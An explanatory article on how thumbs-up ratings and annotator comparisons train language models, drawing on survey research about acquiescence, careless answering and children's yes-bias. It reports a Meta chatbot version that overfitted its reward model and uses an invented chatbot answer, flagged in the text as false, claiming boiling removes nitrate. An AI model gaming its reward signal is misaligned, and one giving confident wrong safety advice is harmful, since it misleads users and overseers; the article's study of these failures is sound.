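# Human feedback from users who rate uncritically or cannot judge quality

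## How a user's rating becomes a training signal

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. A second round of training, in which human reactions play a large part, then shapes how they answer people. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect ratings of a model's outputs and train the model to produce outputs that people, or a second model that predicts people's ratings, score highly. This works only to the extent that raters tend to approve of the better answers, and some raters don't. Uncritical raters approve of an answer more or less regardless of what it contains, while weak raters try to judge but lack the knowledge, time or tools to tell a good answer from a bad one.

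Suppose a ten-year-old doing homework, a farmer who learned to read two years ago, and an accountant with four minutes before her next meeting each ask a chatbot whether boiling well water removes nitrate, a pollutant that washes in from fertiliser. The chatbot replies, in a friendly and tidy paragraph, that ten minutes at a rolling boil will remove it. This is false, and dangerous for babies, because boiling drives off water and leaves the nitrate behind in a higher concentration. All three users tap the thumbs-up. The company's log now holds three identical approvals of a wrong answer, and each looks the same as a chemist's approval of a correct answer.

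### From a tap to a changed model

A thumbs-up is an absolute rating, in which a user judges one answer by itself. The other common form is the pairwise comparison, in which someone sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Both are preference signals, meaning human reactions to a model's output that a developer records and trains on.

OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its customer help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. (A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's may manage whether the teenager's conversations are used for training.) Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also stores the whole conversation when a user presses either button.

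Training on human feedback usually takes three stages, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the language model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then collect pairwise comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. Developers rely mostly on comparisons because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, especially when the aim is something like tact.

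The reward model is often itself a language model. Developers remove its final layer, which predicts words, and put in a layer that outputs a single number, the answer's score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should pick A.

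In training, the choices are known and the scores are not, so the algorithm looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. With the scores above, a vote for A gives a loss of 0.31 and a vote for B gives 1.31, and the less expected vote changes the scores more. Adding 100 to every score would change none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

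The formula also has no term for who made the choice, so the accountant's vote counts as much as the chemist's. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a proposal for correcting ratings person by person, points out that the standard procedure drops the rater's identity and fits one model to everyone's choices.

In the final stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is

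average reward − τ × (distance from the original model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and τ sets how much drifting costs. Liu and colleagues explain why the penalty is there: without it the language model can move into territory where the reward model is wrong, and collect high scores for answers that are no better. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used alternative, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly.

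A formula that compares pairs of replies can't directly use a thumbs-up on a single reply, so developers need another way to train on it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is one of the few detailed accounts of how this is done in a widely used product. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward was a Bradley–Terry model of choices by trained annotators, who picked the more engaging reply in each pair. For ordinary users, the team built separate models to predict the probability that a reply would draw each of several reactions: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" emoji, a written comment, or another message within ten minutes.

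The user data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The team kept two of the predictors, for thumbs-ups and for continued chatting, and used them only to help select training examples. For this kind of selection, a model writes several candidate replies to a real message, and the one a scoring model rates highest joins the training set if its score clears a threshold. A thumbs-up at Meta therefore affects training indirectly, by changing a predictor's estimate of what people like, which helps determine which replies the next version imitates. The team said it predicted thumbs-ups because they indicate a "helpful or accurate response", but the three taps on the nitrate answer do not indicate that.

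The twelfth version of their language model overfitted to the reward model. The reward model scored this version's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, while successful versions had win rates between 50% and 65%. The win rate on internal test conversations was 43.7%, and the depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, but this safeguard protects engagement and would not have caught a false reply that users enjoyed.

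### Who supplies feedback in late 2026

How much human ratings matter depends mainly on whether a program can check the answer. The journalist Josh Dzieza reports that training on people's grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful (excerpted by beSpacific; published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). Software was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs and the model can learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes the technical shift to automatic checks where possible, AI judges elsewhere, and reward models that score answers against such criteria instead of a general preference.

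This has mostly moved human judgement elsewhere rather than removing it. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Recruiters offer attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports. Some researchers expect simulated software environments, where a model learns by completing tasks, to replace part of this work, and in July Mercor bought a company that designs them. Mercor's revenue still grew by 70% in the first half of the year, to $614 million, with about 91% coming from model developers, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026).

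High pay does not guarantee good conditions for judging, and professional raters can be hurried just as users can. Dzieza describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took a Mercor job grading chats between a chatbot and real users on things like tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users were apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. Katya received the offer on a Sunday evening, had an induction call 45 minutes after signing, and worked until she had to sleep. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data (2026)* raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically shift that rater's labels.

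Ordinary users are still a source of training material, and OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 lists them alongside human trainers and researchers. Users give feedback by clicking buttons, by behaviour such as continuing a chat, and by complaining mid-conversation. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether seeing a complaint helps a model fix its answer. A filtering model classified slightly under half of the complaints as applying to anyone who asked the same question, and the rest as personal, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. The researchers kept only the general complaints and had models revise the faulty answers with and without seeing them. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of real conversations with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% and 26%.

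The same experiment gives a reason not to leave all judging to AI. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases that only the revision with the complaint had fixed, and asked a strong AI judge to compare the two revisions. It chose the fixed one in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. These figures are unreliable because a model had also decided what counted as fixed, and on real conversations that model's verdicts matched those of human checkers only weakly (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence is better for answers in which the researchers had planted known errors. There the kappa was 0.81, and the judge still picked the large model's corrected answer only 54.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the small model's. An AI judge can apparently miss an error for the same reason that a model fails to fix it.

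AI judges also have their own rating habits. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared language models with human annotators on a hate-speech questionnaire and found systematic differences in how much it takes for a rater to call a comment hateful. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to require more.

Human ratings matter most in advice, writing, conversation and professional judgement, and least where a test can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics. Nie and colleagues make the same point about social chat, which has no checkable right answer. Raters' mistakes are also hardest to catch on tasks without one.

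### Three ways to approve of a wrong answer

A small model of the rater helps to keep apart the reasons for a mistaken thumbs-up. Let the probability that rater j approves of answer i be

P(approve) = σ(a + βq + cx)

where σ is the same function as in Bradley–Terry. The rater brings a, β and c, and the answer brings q and x:

- a is readiness to approve, before the content of the answer comes into it.
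- q is the real quality of the answer, and β is discrimination, how strongly the rater's approval follows that quality.
- x is the strength of some cue other than quality, such as length, confidence, flattery or the status of the maker, and c is the weight the rater puts on it.

A high value of a means the rater tends to say yes whatever the question, which is called acquiescence. A large c means the rater relies on surface features or shows deference, responding to the standing or wishes of whoever produced the answer. A β near zero means the rater cannot judge quality.

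An example with invented numbers shows how differently these faults affect ratings. In it, q is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and x is 1 for a polished answer and 0 for a plain one.

| Rater | a | β | c | Approves wrong, polished | Approves wrong, plain | Approves right, polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Acquiescent | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
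| Led by the cue | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Unable to judge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The last three raters approve of the polished nitrate answer equally often. Without the polish, the rater who followed the cue is as strict as the careful one. The acquiescent rater still approves of right answers more often than wrong ones, so those ratings hold some information about quality, and the general readiness to approve cancels out in a pairwise comparison. The rater with β = 0 gives no information about quality and reaches an approval rate of 0.73 only because a = 1. With a = 0, that rater would approve at random half the time, so steady approval from someone who cannot judge implies a second fault, either generosity or reliance on a cue.

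This is a simplification for explanation, and nobody has fitted it in this form to the three people at the well. Its parts come from item-response theory, the statistics that psychologists developed for tests and questionnaires. Sachdeva and Boudol use one standard version, the many-facet Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a higher rating equal the score of the thing rated, minus the difficulty of the question, minus the severity of the rater, minus a threshold for each step of the scale. Here, a is the rater's severity with its sign reversed. Rasch models give every rater the same slope; β comes from related models that let slopes differ, and cx is an extra term for cues. Developers already worry about the effect of cues. Meta's team filtered its comparison pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model would not learn to score those.

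The simplification treats quality as one number, though two sensible people may want different things from a recipe. It also lumps all cues together and holds a person's *a* fixed, though a long Sunday night might well change it.

The child, the farmer and the accountant could each approve everything, defer to the machine or be unable to judge in the time they have, or all three, so we can't infer the fault from the type of user. The child may be the only one who tried to check the answer. The farmer may know that boiling doesn't remove nitrate and approve the answer out of politeness, and the accountant may approve every answer to clear the screen.

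The limited evidence suggests that group labels explain little of the difference between raters. Raj fitted a separate offset and slope, rough counterparts of a and β, to each of 1,394 people in PRISM, a public collection of ratings with participants from 75 countries. These individual corrections cut the error in predicting a person's scores by 8.6%. Most of that gain came from the offsets, which capture a person's tendency to score everything high or everything low. Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English accounted for the differences. Only an effect of gender on the offset held up, and it explained under 2% of the variation. PRISM's participants were adults working online, so the result does not cover children or new readers. Raj's slope also measures agreement with a reward model's scores, which is a stand-in for quality.

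Raters who share training also differ from one another. *VetScore (2026)* applied a Rasch model to veterinary students' and practitioners' scores of how harmful various claims could be, and found that individuals used the scale in substantially different ways, each fairly consistently. Identifying a person's particular fault takes repeated ratings from them. In Raj's data, an individual correction began to work better than the average correction at about five ratings per person.

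## Acquiescence and low-effort answers

Readiness to approve, the *a* in the model of a single rater, distorts opinion polls as well as thumbs-up ratings, so survey researchers have studied it for more than sixty years. When a poll asks people whether they agree with a statement, some of those who agree would also have agreed with its opposite. Researchers have measured this habit, and the shortcuts that often go with it, far more carefully in questionnaires than in chatbot ratings.

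### Four steps to an answer

In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) explain to AI researchers the four steps that survey methodologists distinguish in a careful answer. The respondent understands the question and the options, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgement, and fits that judgement to one of the available responses. To rate the nitrate answer this way, the accountant would have to decide what a thumbs-up means (for example, that the reply was correct, clear or friendly), remember what she knows about boiling, work out that it leaves dissolved things behind, and then express "I doubt it" with one of two buttons.

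Even a conscientious person can fail at any of these steps. Satisficing means cutting them short and settling for the first response that seems good enough. Eye-tracking studies that Eckman and colleagues cite show respondents ticking boxes without reading the whole list, and shortcuts become more common as a questionnaire gets longer. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* lists six habits that satisficing can produce: agreeing, saying "don't know", choosing the midpoint, choosing the extremes, choosing from the top of the list, and giving the same answer to every item in a grid.

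Low-effort answers can be negative as well as positive, since some respondents notice that each "yes" brings follow-up questions and start saying "no". People taking shortcuts choose whichever response takes the least effort. For a chatbot user, that is to give no rating at all, but a paid annotator has to click something to reach the next item, so an annotator's shortcuts end up in the data.

### Why people say yes

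The most familiar explanation of acquiescence is that it saves effort. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a two-stage version, in which a person accepts a statement in understanding it and can reject it only by reconsidering, so someone who skips the second stage agrees with everything. If saving effort fully explained acquiescence, agreeing answers should be quick, but Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different Styles, Different Times*, found across three studies that they were slower. Paying for effort doesn't seem to reduce acquiescence either. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, found similar levels of it on factual questions even when respondents earned money for correct answers.

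These results fit better with the idea that people say yes when they don't know what to say, since paying them doesn't give them the knowledge they lack. *Words Don’t Come Easy* found that people's answers about difficult adjectives correlated strongly even when the adjectives described unrelated traits, which looks like a general habit of agreeing with unfamiliar words. Hill and Roberts saw more acquiescence in China than in the United States, perhaps because many of the rumours they asked about were American.

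People may also agree out of politeness, especially when the person asking has higher standing. The World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them* reports that in Paraguay, patients interviewed at home a few days after a clinic visit expressed 40% less satisfaction than patients interviewed at the clinic. Patients at home have no staff around to offend, but by then they may also know whether the treatment worked, so the difference can't be attributed to politeness alone.

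Other researchers treat acquiescence as a stable trait. Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A new model for Acquiescence*, cite studies in which a person's tendency to agree stayed fairly stable across topics and over months, although findings conflict on what kind of person has this tendency. Another explanation is that some people don't read the question. Random clicking would produce as many noes as yeses, so inattention creates a yes bias only if careless people favour the "agree" side.

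These causes can operate together, and *Individual, situational, and cultural correlates of acquiescent responding* treats acquiescence as a joint product of the person, the situation and the culture. Which cause dominates in a given group of raters still matters, because an "I can't tell" button might help people who lack knowledge but would do nothing about people who aren't reading.

### Separating agreement from yes-saying

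Researchers can't tell from a single question whether a person agrees with a statement or says yes to everything, so they ask for reactions to both the statement and its reverse. Suppose a developer shows the nitrate answer to a group of users split randomly in half. One half can only agree or disagree with "This answer is correct", and the other half can only agree or disagree with "This answer contains a mistake". Suppose also that 30 of every 100 users agree with whatever statement they see.

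| Of every 100 users | "This answer is correct" | "This answer contains a mistake" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 think it is correct | agree | disagree |
| 30 think it is wrong | disagree | agree |
| 30 agree with anything | agree | agree |
| Total agreeing | 70 | 60 |

With the first wording alone, the developer would record 70% approval. With the other wording, only the 40 users who deny that there is a mistake count as approving. If acquiescence had no effect, the two approval rates would match apart from sampling error, so the gap of 30 points gives the share of yes-sayers. (If some users disagreed with everything, they would cancel out some of the yes-sayers, and the gap would show only the difference between the two groups.)

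Hill and Roberts turn this into a correction. They write each person's recorded answer as

Y = Y* + Dδ

where Y* is the answer without acquiescence, δ is the person's acquiescence, and D is 1 for the original statement and −1 for the reversed one. Averaging the results for the two versions estimates the group's Y*, and half the gap between them estimates its δ. In the example this gives approval of 55% and an acquiescence of 15 points.

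The corrected figure is still higher than the 40% who actually think the answer is correct. The method counts half of the yes-sayers as believers, because their responses don't show what they would otherwise have thought. It also assumes that acquiescence affects both wordings equally. Researchers can't test that assumption with these data, so Hill and Roberts advise them to publish the results for each wording as well.

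Researchers can measure one person's tendency to say yes or no regardless of content by having that person rate both a statement and its opposite. *The Developmental Psychometrics of Big Five Self-Reports* (Soto, John and colleagues, 2008) used 16 pairs of opposites from a personality questionnaire, such as "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet", rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A person who gives one statement a 5 and its opposite a 1 averages 3, the midpoint, while someone who gives both a 5 averages 5. Across all 32 statements, the distance of a person's average from the midpoint is a usable measure of yes-saying (above 3) or no-saying (below 3).

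### Satisfied patients and false rumours

In *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, Dunsch, Evans and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned half of more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria to hear positive statements about their visit and half to hear negative ones. Patients expressed satisfaction 95% of the time in the first group and 87% in the second, so wording alone raised dissatisfaction from 5% to 13%.

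On one item, satisfaction dropped by 19 points. According to the World Bank account by one of the researchers, 88% of patients agreed that "The lab fees were reasonable today", but only 69% disagreed that "The lab fees were too expensive". These statements aren't exact opposites, so acquiescence may not account for the whole drop. But satisfaction fell on 10 of the 11 items, so the general result doesn't depend on this pair.

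High approval also hides differences in quality. In another Nigerian study that the World Bank describes, at least 90% of patients agreed with every one of 20 positive statements, and neither missing medicines nor a lack of electricity lowered these figures. Satisfaction was slightly higher where staff had better medical knowledge. In the model of the rater, such differences look small when a is high. With β = 1, an increase in the quality of care from −0.5 to 0.5 raises approval from 38% to 62% if a = 0, but only from 92% to 97% if a = 3. The patients are equally sensitive to quality in both cases, but a researcher needs many more of them to detect the smaller difference.

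Hill and Roberts applied the method to political beliefs. They put 53 questions to thousands of people in six surveys in the United States and China, and randomly gave each person either the original or the reversed version of each question. For example, one version said that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and the other said that he had not. For 52 of the 53 questions, the original wording produced the higher estimate of belief.

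One paper concludes that acquiescence inflates measured false beliefs by up to 50%. One of the widest gaps between the original and reversed wordings, however, concerned a real event, the FBI director's 2016 notice to Congress about new emails in the Hillary Clinton investigation. Measured belief was 64% with the original wording and 22% with the reversed wording. The average is 43%, so the original wording inflated the figure by about half. Most effects were much smaller, with a mean of 8.9 for the 35 questions that had an exact negation and 7.3 for the others.

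Acquiescence also distorted comparisons between groups. People were more likely to accept widely reported fake headlines that suited their politics, but this relationship was 45% weaker with the reversed wording. A chatbot developer who compares approval rates between groups of users could likewise mistake a difference in yes-saying for a difference in taste.

### The result that vanished

Hill and Roberts also reported that less educated people acquiesced more. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, traced this finding to a coding error. In one survey, the company that supplied respondents had used the code −3105 for people whose education fitted none of its categories. The analysis treated the code as an amount of education, which distorted the result even though only 14 of the 2,055 respondents had that code. Without them, the relationship reversed,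 and people who reported a postgraduate degree acquiesced most. Hill and Roberts published a correction.

This contradicted decades of research, so Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025. They recruited 2,193 people through the original supplier, Lucid (now part of Cint), and 3,036 from a higher-quality panel run by Bovitz, where they could check people's stated education against the company's records.

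| Sample | Gap between the two wordings | Change in the gap per level of education |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Roberts, corrected | 14.7 points | +2.2 points |
| Lucid/Cint, 2025 | 11.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Bovitz, 2025 | 4.9 points | −0.3 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

In the better panel, acquiescence fell to a third of the original estimate but was still clearly present. Its relationship with education disappeared, so the results also don't support the older belief that less educated people acquiesce more.

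Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and dishonest respondents produced the odd result. People who falsely claim a postgraduate degree probably don't read the questions carefully either, and because real postgraduates are a small group, a few impostors can shift the group's average. One new question was about the false story that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. On Lucid, the wording moved the answers of self-described postgraduates by nearly 25 points, while on the Bovitz panel it made no significant difference at any level of education. Among Lucid respondents who passed every attention check, the link with education was weaker but still there.

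An AI company that pays more for raters with degrees gives people the same reason to claim a degree they don't have. It also can't rely on an estimate of acquiescence from someone else's raters, because acquiescence on the same questions differed more than twofold between two American panels.

### Schooling, age and country

In large representative samples, people with less schooling tend to acquiesce more, but the effect is small. Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak (2017) analysed almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries in *Acquiescence response styles*. Rammstedt gives the effect sizes in a lecture on this research, *Quality of survey responses*. Differences between countries accounted for 15% of the variation in acquiescence, and differences between people within countries for the other 85%. Schooling explained about 3% of the variation between individuals, equivalent to a correlation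 of roughly 0.17. Conservative values explained 4.5%, age 0.4% and gender nothing measurable. All the predictors together left about 90% of the individual variation unexplained.

Countries with more corruption had more acquiescence, and corruption alone accounted for 47% of the variation between countries. This is weak evidence that corruption is the cause, because the comparison covers only about 20 countries and corrupt countries differ from others in many ways.

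In telephone interviews with 926 people, those with less schooling acquiesced more even though interviewers read the questions aloud. Difficulty with reading therefore does not seem to explain the link between schooling and acquiescence.

Even if acquiescence has only a small effect on average, it can distort the pattern of people's answers. Psychologists usually find five broad personality traits in questionnaire data from students. In representative German samples, Rammstedt found them clearly only among people with the most schooling. This is because a person who agrees with everything claims to be both outgoing and reserved, and enough such people make opposites appear to go together. Once the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers, the five traits emerged at every level of schooling. Similarly, if users rated a chatbot's replies separately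 for accuracy and friendliness, generous raters could make the two qualities appear related.

For age, the best evidence comes from Soto and colleagues, who examined 230,047 volunteers aged 10 to 20 on a personality website. Average acquiescence did not change with age, but its variance fell from 0.14 at age 10 to 0.07 at age 20. Ten-year-olds typically differed from their group's average by about 0.37 points (one standard deviation) on the five-point scale, and twenty-year-olds by about 0.26. A correction based on the average ten-year-old would therefore be wrong for many individual ten-year-olds. The children had chosen to take a 44-item test written for eleven-year-old readers, and the study did not cover the yes bias of younger children.

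Findings conflict on how acquiescence relates to age and education in adults. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* cites some studies in which older people acquiesced more than younger people, some in which they acquiesced less, and some that found no difference. Most of the studies it cites on education found that less educated people acquiesced more, but three found no relationship. These findings don't justify discounting someone's ratings because they left school early.

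### Remedies and their costs

Balanced questionnaires contain equal numbers of positive and negative statements, so yes-saying cancels out of the total. They are longer, because measuring acquiescence requires many extra items (Posten and Steinmetz, 2022). It is also hard to write a statement that cleanly reverses another. On a question about whether the US government planned the 9/11 attacks, Hill and Roberts found a gap in the opposite direction from the one expected, and they suspect that their reversed wording was at fault.

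Another approach is to replace agreement scales with answers specific to the question. Instead of rating their agreement that "the reply was clear", a user would choose among "very clear", "fairly clear" and "unclear". Agree/disagree scales remain popular because one set of answers fits any mixture of statements, which Schick, Behr and colleagues (2026) describe as easy and efficient. Question-specific answers give the designer more to write and the respondent more to read.

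The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, shows people two opposing statements and asks which is more likely to be true. Cruz and colleagues prefer this format to agree/disagree questions in most cases. Pairwise comparisons of chatbot replies have the same structure, so raters cannot just say yes. But a person with no view still has to choose, and may take whichever option comes first.

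Survey researchers have long disagreed about offering a "don't know" option. Supporters say that having no opinion is a legitimate answer, and critics say that the option gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. Fears that people will overuse it seem exaggerated for data labelling. In one experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite, fewer than 3% of labellers chose "don't know", and offering it did not change the overall distribution of labels. In another, labellers marked some types of text as uncertain more often, and a model trained on the data struggled with the same types. However, the option does not prevent acquiescence. On the Bovitz panel, the effect of wording was strongest when respondents could answer "not sure".

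A question can ask what happened instead of how someone feels about it. A clinic could ask whether the nurse explained how to take the medicine, and a chatbot could ask whether the user checked the answer or had to ask again. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that wording affects opinion questions more than factual ones. But people can forget an event or fail to notice it, and Hill and Roberts found about as much acquiescence on political facts as on rumours. Events also don't always show whether an answer was good, since the farmer could boil the well water exactly as instructed and report that everything went well.

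Simpler wording can reduce acquiescence, but it can also be vaguer. In an experiment with 2,234 people in the United States and Britain, Rammstedt and colleagues reduced acquiescence by shortening the items of a personality questionnaire, for instance replacing "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" with "Is caring". But *Don’t Keep It Too Simple*, which reports on a sample of the same size and probably the same people, found that the simpler items separated the personality traits less cleanly and were no more reliable, even among people with less schooling.

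When people answer carelessly only because they are rushing, asking them to slow down can help. Eckman and colleagues cite a study in which web surveys warned respondents who were answering too fast. The respondents slowed down and did not abandon the survey.

### The same habits in AI training data

Eckman and colleagues argue that collecting labels for AI closely resembles running a survey, and that AI developers have mostly ignored what survey researchers know. In both cases a person reads something on a screen, forms a judgement and picks from a list. But a labeller judges hundreds of similar items and often continues until bored, whereas a survey ends when the questions run out. To save time, some companies show a suggested label and ask the labeller to confirm it. This is in effect an agree/disagree question, and labellers tend to leave errors in the suggestions uncorrected.

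Kern and colleagues found that the layout of a task can substantially change the labels. They randomly assigned 917 American annotators to five versions of a task and had them label the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Annotators who saw both labels on one screen marked 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. Those who judged a whole batch for hate speech before starting on offensive language marked 33.5% as hate speech, and those who judged offensive language first marked 59.0% as offensive.

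The layout also affected the models Kern and colleagues trained on the labels. The model trained on one-screen labels was the least accurate at detecting offensive language, at 77.2% on tweets labelled under all five layouts, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Separate questions may make annotators consider each label properly, but yes/no questions also invite acquiescence. The experiment can't show how much each effect contributed because the tweets have no agreed true labels. Annotators also applied each label less often when asked about it in the second batch. Fatigue is a plausible reason, which would mean that tired annotators here said yes less often rather than more often.

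Some ratings reflect no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers, apparently because they had no view and were only being cooperative. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Unlike people who habitually agree, whose answers are predictable, people with no attitude may answer differently each time.

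In another *Position* paper, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in two public collections of ratings. One was PRISM, the international set of chatbot ratings that Raj used to correct individual raters. The other was PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The researchers compared pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or very similar material, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

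One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard friendly reply, three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a correct explanation of whether one may bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find), giving it 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. In PluriHarms, an annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

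Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 PRISM cases in which the question, reply and model were all identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, 4 as confusion or carelessness, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. In one case, a person scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers counted this as a constructed preference because a reader could see the reply as either balanced or evasive.

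The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% they called non-attitudes is a share of the contradictions and doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. They also used their own judgement to sort the cases, and one criterion was whether the content gave any plausible basis for a preference. Their finding that every inconsistency about greetings and other generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows largely from that criterion. Scores can also shift because of what a rater has just seen, as when a very hateful post makes the next one seem milder.

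Their results on harm ratings matter more for training. Annotators with below-average inconsistency rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on the 100-point scale than the others did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were random noise around a shared opinion, removing it should not move the average in one direction. A developer who used the unfiltered ratings to train a model to refuse harmful requests would get a more permissive model.

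It is less clear that the filtered verdicts are better. An annotator who scores every request near 100 will appear very consistent and raise the average, even without reading the requests. Part of the link between consistency and severity could therefore come from scores near the top of the scale, which have little room to vary. The 18.6% shows how much the verdicts depend on which annotators a developer keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model or how widespread the problem is. They also accept that many ratings probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better.

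Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict which annotators would be inconsistent. Demographic, political, psychological and behavioural measures explained almost none of the variation, much as Raj found for generosity in scoring. Small effects remain possible, but no simple screening question would have identified the inconsistent annotators in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues reject inattention as the main cause because the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. The Lucid results weaken that argument, since passing such checks did not guarantee careful answers there.

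They recommend showing raters a few items twice, which takes little extra work and would expose people whose answers change at random. It would not expose acquiescent raters, who would approve of the same reply both times. To catch them, a developer has to include a reversed question or a reply that no attentive person could approve of. Ordinary chat logs usually contain neither repeated items nor reversed questions.

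## What children's ratings record

Developmental psychologists build these checks into their experiments with children by asking questions whose answers they already know and making "yes" the right answer as often as "no". Two-year-olds rarely rate chatbots, but experiments with toddlers show readiness to approve almost in isolation. Studies of schoolchildren, mostly by researchers who test games and educational software, show what ratings look like at older ages.

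### Yes and no before the age of six

In *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions*, Fritzley and Lee (2003) asked children aged two to five about familiar and unfamiliar objects. Two-year-olds consistently said "yes" too often. Four- and five-year-olds showed no bias on questions they could understand, but leaned towards "no" on questions that made no sense. Three-year-olds gave mixed results across the four experiments, which suggests that the yes bias fades at around that age.

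In a follow-up, *Young Children's Response Tendencies Toward Yes–No Questions Concerning Actions*, Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee (2013) measured such a bias in 120 Canadian children, 30 at each age from two to five. The experimenter would, for example, roll a ball and then ask "Did I roll the ball?", "Did I bounce the ball?" and "Did I twireno the ball?" For each set of three yes-questions and three no-questions, the researchers subtracted the number of correct noes from the number of correct yeses. A child who says "yes" to everything scores 3 − 0 = 3, and a child who gets everything right scores 3 − 3 = 0. Random guessing would also average zero, but the older children who scored near zero were answering accurately.

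The two-year-olds again said "yes" too often to every kind of question. They had watched the action moments earlier and nearly all could copy it afterwards, so forgetting doesn't explain their answers, although some may not have known the verb. From the age of three, the children in this experiment tended to say "no" to the nonsense questions. They almost never admitted that they didn't understand. The experimenter told the children three times that they could say "I don't know", but they did so in only 1.6% of their answers. No two-year-old said it, and only a third of the five-year-olds said it even once. Thirty college students said it more often, but still to only 43% of the nonsense questions.

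In a second experiment with 80 other children, the researchers repeated the questions a week later without showing the actions again. The answers shifted towards "no", and four- and five-year-olds now showed a "no" bias even on some questions they understood, such as those about kicking a toothbrush.

A developer therefore couldn't look up a child's readiness to approve, *a* in the model of a single rater, by age alone. It is high at two, and it can drop below zero in a five-year-old who is confused or has forgotten. A thumbs-down from that five-year-old may mean "I didn't follow that" rather than "that was wrong". Subtracting an average yes bias from the child's ratings would then make them less accurate.

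The age at which the yes bias ends also varies between countries. In Japan and Vietnam, Okanda and Itakura found the bias up to age four but not at five. They once described it as common to all languages and cultures, but they and Fritzley and Lee later questioned that view. In *Do Japanese children say 'yes' to their mothers*, Okanda and Itakura (2007) found a strong yes bias in two- and three-year-olds talking to their own mothers at home, so the bias isn't limited to unfamiliar adults.

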